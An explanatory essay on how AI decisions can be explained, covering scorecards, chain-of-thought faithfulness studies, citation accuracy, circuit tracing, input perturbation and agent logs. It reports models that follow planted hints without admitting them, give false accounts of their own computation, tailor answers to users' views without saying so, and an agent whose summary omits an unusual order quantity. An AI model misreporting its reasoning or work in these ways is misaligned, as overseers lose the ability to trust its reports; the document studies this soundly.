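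An additive model is readable only if its curves and surfaces are simple. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces in many additive models are so irregular that nobody can interpret them or check them against domain knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts the surface for each pair of features to a simple bump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and approached the accuracy of those with unrestricted surfaces. A proof by Günther and colleagues supports Koike's concern. It shows that SHAP attributions remain uninformative for an additive model if its curves may be arbitrarily jagged, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly.

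Small differences in accuracy can still affect many people. If a lender decides 100,000 applications a year, a readable model that is right 90% of the time makes 1,000 more mistakes than a complex one that is right 91% of the time. But tests on past records don't count the mistakes that people correct after reading the rule, such as refusals based on somebody else's missed payment. If the readable model leads to more than 1,000 extra corrections a year, it produces better decisions overall. For high-stakes decisions based on tables, it is reasonable to expect an organisation to try a readable model first and show what it would lose by using one.

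The reply to Rudin is much stronger for text generation because, as Suzuki and Wang point out, computers did not generate text well until large language models arrived. A hospital that wants software to summarise a patient's history cannot use a scorecard instead.

### Explanations for models of increasing complexity

For a scorecard, the best explanation is the rule itself with the applicant's figures filled in, such as 40 + 28 − 12 = 56, where approval requires 60. The applicant can then check every input and work out whether different inputs would have changed the decision. Even a thirty-line scorecard fits on a page with the applicant's points printed beside each line. The bank should also confirm that the rule is complete, because the page would be misleading if decisions also depended on a hidden list of account numbers.

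A model that adds up the outputs of several hundred decision trees won't fit on a page, so the bank should give the main reasons for its decision and state over what range they hold. It might write: "We would have approved your application at any income from 40,000 to 70,000 euros if nothing else in your record had changed." As income varies, each tree's output changes only at fixed thresholds, so a program can check this claim exactly by testing each threshold in the range and one income between each neighbouring pair.

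The condition that nothing else changes matters because an applicant who takes a better-paid job may lose credit for long service with one employer, and the model might then refuse them even at 45,000 euros. The bank should test the changes that are likely to occur together and list the ones it has tested. A narrower claim is also easier to keep short and accurate. Rao proves that, for a given length, the best description of a model's behaviour near one input is at least as accurate in the worst case as the best description of its behaviour everywhere.

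For a very complex model, an organisation can offer tested claims about the behaviour that matters to the recipient's purpose. Rao proposes that regulators specify, for each purpose, which inputs matter, how much error is tolerable and what form the explanation may take. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft prescriptions and wants to know whether the model suggests drugs to which the patient is allergic. If it suggests none in 3,000 randomly chosen cases of patients with allergies, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. The model's complexity doesn't affect this limit, because the test counts outputs without describing how the model produces them. The limit applies only to similar patients and to the version tested.

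Such a claim doesn't explain any one prescription. A doctor can make up for this by checking the draft against the patient's record. A refused borrower usually can't do the same, and may need a reason that reliably holds for their own case. If a lender can't get such a reason from its model, it should use a simpler model for that decision.

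## What can explain the output of a language model or an AI agent?

No scorecard can replace a language model that answers questions in free text, so its users have to rely on partial explanations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The patient was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The researchers asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and the model answered "visual disturbances".

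A developer could offer the doctor four things as an explanation:

| Explanation | In this case | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | The symptoms suggest pre-eclampsia (a dangerous complication of pregnancy), and disturbed vision can mean it is becoming severe | Is there a good argument for the answer? |
| Cited source | A clinical guideline that lists disturbed vision as a warning sign | Does independent evidence support the answer? |
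| Trace of the internal computation | The pregnancy and the blood pressure activated the model's representation of pre-eclampsia, which led to the answer | How did the model compute the answer? |
| Altered input | The model's answer about the same patient if she were not pregnant | What did the answer depend on? |

Lindsey and colleagues published the reasoning and the trace. The doctor could also ask for other things, such as the guideline or the altered question.

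### Reasoning that the model writes

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its reasons after its answer, so the reasons can't have produced the answer. Newer "reasoning models" write a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, but it may leave out other influences.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested models on prompts with planted biases, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert (recounted in Young's *Lie to Me*, 2026). The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning didn't mention it.

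Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often this happens:

1. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked again with a hint that pointed to a different option. There were six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and a piece of code that seemed to leak the answer key.
3. They selected the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
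4. They counted how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" reports that when models used a hint in the prompt to reach an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed account isn't necessarily a more complete one.

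Young repeated the test in 2026 with 12 models whose weights are public. The rates at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend on how researchers identify an acknowledgement, since three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a cruder keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A user who reads only the answer may therefore miss an influence that a developer could see in the chain of thought.

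The post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* describes another 2026 test of 30 models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had reported that its newer models hardly used such hints any more, but every Claude model in the test still followed some of them. All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 points. Some of this gap arose because models can reach the right answer without the hint. Removing questions that a model sometimes answered correctly on its own reduced the gap to 19 points.

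OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged them. However, OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of these models' reasoning, which may have left out mentions of the hints. The test also failed to reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1, and two language models disagreed considerably when judging the same texts.

Hint tests detect only one kind of unfaithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is plausible if the hint only drew attention to an option and the written argument then settled the matter. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

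- The model has already settled on an answer and writes reasons to fit it. Researchers can test this with hints.
- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more text, but the words don't reflect that computation. Researchers can change or remove parts of the text and see whether the model does worse.
- The exact wording carries hidden information. Researchers can paraphrase the text and see whether the model does worse.

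Davies and Bearman found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reports a full set of these tests. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal tests, but less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, however, suggested that the model's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations.

Stated reasoning is most useful to someone who can judge it as an argument. An obstetrician can check whether the symptoms fit pre-eclampsia, regardless of how the model reached its answer. An auditor can treat an admission in the text, such as "the leaked code gives B", as a good lead, but can't conclude from the absence of one that nothing improper influenced the answer. A refused applicant who has a right to know the principles "actually applied" needs more than stated reasoning.

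### Sources that the model cites

A model usually cites sources by searching the web and attaching links to its claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim. A language model made the last two judgements, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions about support.

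| Model | Link works | Right topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who clicks a link and glances at the page will almost always be reassured, but the page may not support the claim. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

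These figures may be somewhat too low, because the software that extracted the claims assigned each link to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no link of its own, and the link may have been intended for only some of them. Other tests give different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Developers have since released newer models, so a user can't assume any particular rate for the one they use.

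Even a source that supports the claim may be unreliable. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that language models responded to how methodical a source sounded but hardly at all to whether its statistics were possible, and that letting the models reason first didn't help.

A citation also doesn't show where the answer came from. The model might have learned about pre-eclampsia in training and found the guideline afterwards. But the doctor mainly needs to know whether the advice is sound, and a passage from a guideline can help show that. Citations are the easiest of the four explanations for lay users to check, provided the link leads to the relevant passage rather than to a 90-page document.

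### Tracing the computation

Lindsey and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers in four steps:

1. They trained a more readable "replacement model" to imitate part of the original. It has 30 million features, many of which stand for a recognisable concept, such as Texas or pre-eclampsia.
2. They ran a question through it and recorded which features became active and how these affected each other.
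3. They removed the weak connections, then grouped and labelled the remaining features by hand.
4. They suppressed some of these groups in the original model to see whether its output changed as the trace predicted.

The patient's pregnancy contributed most to the pre-eclampsia features, followed by her blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead. Loss of appetite is a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which the trace had shown as the competing diagnosis.

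In this case, the trace broadly agrees with the model's stated reasons. But the two differed when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for 36 + 59. The model reached 95 by combining a rough estimate of the sum, about 92, with a separate calculation that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

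The schoolbook account describes a correct way to add, but the model did not add that way. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to explain by imitating explanations in their training data and learn to add through a separate process. If so, the false account need not be an attempt to deceive.

Tracing is still far from a general method. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those traces captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The published cases are selected successes. The replacement model also reproduces the original model imperfectly, so a trace is a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it.

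Researchers have made progress on several of these problems:

- The original method didn't explain attention, the part of the model that moves information between words. Anthropic has since developed a way to break this down too.
- Tassis and Crovella (2026) trace what causes a model's attention in a single run, without a replacement model.
- The AI company Goodfire, in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, reproduced the tracing method's results on a mechanism that researchers already understood, though with hints of some differences.
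- Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns a model's internal activity directly into text. One model writes a description of the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description, so training rewards descriptions that preserve information.

The text from the last method is much easier to read than a graph of features, but Dubach points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the text can contain false claims and depends on which layer of the model the researchers examine. These advances make traces easier to produce and read, but they don't provide a new figure to replace "about a quarter".

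For now, traces are tools for developers and for auditors with access to a model's weights. A doctor couldn't produce one and would have to trust the specialist who chose and labelled the features.

### Changing the input

Anyone who can use a model can ask it the same question with one detail changed. If the answer about the patient stays the same when she isn't pregnant, her pregnancy wasn't necessary for it. A language model can give different answers to identical questions, so asking each version once could mislead, and the doctor should ask each several times. If the answer includes visual disturbances in 19 of 20 runs with the pregnancy and 4 of 20 without it, the pregnancy clearly matters.

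The hint studies use this kind of test to check stated reasoning, since a hint is a change to the input. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used more ordinary changes. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked for an explanation of each answer. Other language models then predicted the first model's answer about a similar case that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

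(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they close 10 of the 30 percentage points left to gain, so the result is 33%. The actual results ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' explanations of their own answers also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Self-explanations therefore seem to contain some information about how a model decides.

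A model's explanations of its own answers can also be badly wrong. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to predict the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would avoid intervening because the same number would die either way. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although its first explanation would have led a reader to expect it to continue.

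The predictors in this study were language models, so people might gain more or less from the same explanations. The cases came from simple data tables, which have far fewer details to change than a long conversation or document.

Altering inputs suits developers and auditors best, because they can run thousands of variations. A doctor can try two or three on an important case. A person affected by the output usually has no access to the system, so they depend on someone else to run the test.

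### What an agent did

An AI agent searches, reads files, sends messages and uses other software, so its output is a series of actions rather than one answer. For example, a hospital manager might ask an agent to restock a drug, with an order that a pharmacist has to approve. The agent might check the stock, read the supplier's emails, compare prices and propose buying 400 boxes instead of the usual 40.

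The log lists every action in order, including an email that offered a discount on 400 boxes. The agent's summary, "Found a price 15% below last month's", is true but leaves out the quantity. A replay runs the task again from a saved point, on a copy of the hospital's systems so that the agent can't place a real order.

| | User (the manager) | Expert who approves (the pharmacist) | Investigator |
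|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Usually too long to read, but useful for checking one action | The exact order and the email behind it | What happened, when, and with which version of the agent |
| Summary | A quick account of the result | A guide to what to check first | What the agent reported, to compare with the log |
| Replay | Rarely worth the effort | Whether the order changes if the email is missing | Whether a suspected cause made a difference |

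The pharmacist shouldn't approve the order from the summary alone. Before the agent sends the order, they need to know exactly what it will do, how that differs from usual practice and where the unusual figure came from. Ordinary software can take the quantity directly from the order form and compare it with previous orders, so this part of the explanation doesn't have to depend on the agent's own account.

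An investigator can see from the log that the agent read the email before it chose 400 boxes, but not that the email caused the choice. Replaying the task with and without the email can test this. If the agent orders 400 boxes in 18 of 20 replays with the email and 1 of 20 without it, the email almost certainly caused the choice. The UK AI Security Institute also used replays to reject the idea that Mythos 5 had attacked a real project only because it lacked the facts. But a replay requires the same model version and a realistic copy of the agent's environment.

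Logs become harder to use when several agents share a task. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a method for research systems in which one agent may search, another take notes and a third write the report. The method samples sentences from each agent's work and checks them against what that agent received. An investigator can then see whether a false citation began in the notes or in the final draft, which they can't tell from the finished report alone.

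Many logs include the agent's reasoning between actions, but this reasoning may be less complete than a chatbot's. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions that divide opinion, such as whether a county should resettle refugees. The models also received information about the user's views, either in the user's message or in a tool's output, such as the results of a search of the user's email. When an answer matched those views, the researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to them.

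All 15 models stated this less often when the information came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably reduce the difference. Some answers would have matched the user's views anyway, so a missing statement doesn't always mean a hidden influence. Still, agents get much of their information from tools, and the pharmacist's agent might well act on the supplier's email without mentioning it in its reasoning.

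The reasoning can also be hard to read. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI published a report on a misbehaving agent, it included "plain-language interpretations" beside the reasoning of the agent's helpers. An investigator would also want the original text, since interpretations can introduce errors.

### A model that teaches its user

A model could discuss its answer with the user instead of giving a fixed explanation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should infer what its user knows and misunderstands, then help the user understand the model over many turns, without waiting to be asked the right question. In one imagined example, a chess program detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and sets puzzles that gradually teach a concept human players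 don't have.

Letting people ask questions fits what they want from explanations better than a standard text does. A manager could ask why the agent ordered so much, and a pharmacist could ask whether the drug would expire before the hospital used it. Kim and colleagues also value the user's understanding for its own sake, because they fear that people will otherwise fall behind as models improve.

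The main objection is that the system is explaining itself. If someone had asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to teach them how it added 36 and 59, it could have given a good lesson on carrying the 1. The student would have learned to add but formed a false belief about how the model does it. A model that adapts its explanation to the user may also change the content to suit what the user wants to hear, and the experiment by Gema and colleagues suggests that it may not disclose this.

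Kim and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their approach may not suit deceptive models, and that inspecting a model's internals directly may be better where safety is critical. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internal activity, because a deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers can see.

Two people may also come away from their conversations with different explanations. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that this makes the results hard to reproduce or compare. Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a report at the end for others to check. An auditor could read this report, but it would have the same weakness as an agent's summary of its own work.

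The objection is strongest when the user has no other evidence. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that a model's account of itself is informative often enough to be worth testing. A better design would therefore let the model talk to the user but take the facts from another source. In Xuan and colleagues' chatbot, for example, conventional software calculated the explanations. If the pharmacist asked why the agent wanted 400 boxes, the agent could show the relevant line of the supplier's email and offer to rerun the task without it. The agent might still steer the pharmacist towards tests that wouldn't expose a problem, so an investigator should choose their own tests.
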